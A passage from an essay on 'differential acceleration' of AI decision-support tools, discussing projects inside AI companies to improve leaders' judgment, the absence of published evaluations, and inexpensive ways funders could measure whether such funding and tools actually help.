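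Work inside AI companies could matter more than any of these efforts. In his 2024 article for Forethought, Finnveden recommended starting projects there because the companies' leaders are among the people he most wants to help, and because outsiders may fall behind if the companies keep their best models to themselves. A team inside could also plan around models that the company hasn't released. His main doubt was that the technology might not be good enough yet, or might need a lot of tedious work that later models would make useless. Models have improved a great deal since then, but no AI company appears to have published the budget, users or results of a programme to improve its own leaders' judgment. If such programmes exist in private, outsiders can't tell whether the advice is good or whether anyone follows it.

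No published evaluation shows that any of these efforts sped up the arrival of a useful tool, or that any resulting tool improved a major decision. This is only weak evidence that differential acceleration doesn't work, because most of the projects are less than two years old and their funding is tiny by AI industry standards. A few hundred thousand dollars in prizes would be unlikely to move *A* by months even if the four levers work as well as their proponents hope.

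Funders could find out more quite cheaply. They could compare how many of the applicants they supported, and how many they narrowly rejected, had a working tool with regular users a year later. If the rejected applicants did nearly as well, the funding probably did little to speed up the work. To learn whether a tool improves decisions, funders could ask a board to write down what it intends to do, and why, before it sees the AI's advice. A reviewer could later see what the advice changed and, in some cases, whether the change was for the better. The board has to write this down beforehand because people who have read good advice soon find it hard to remember what they thought without it.
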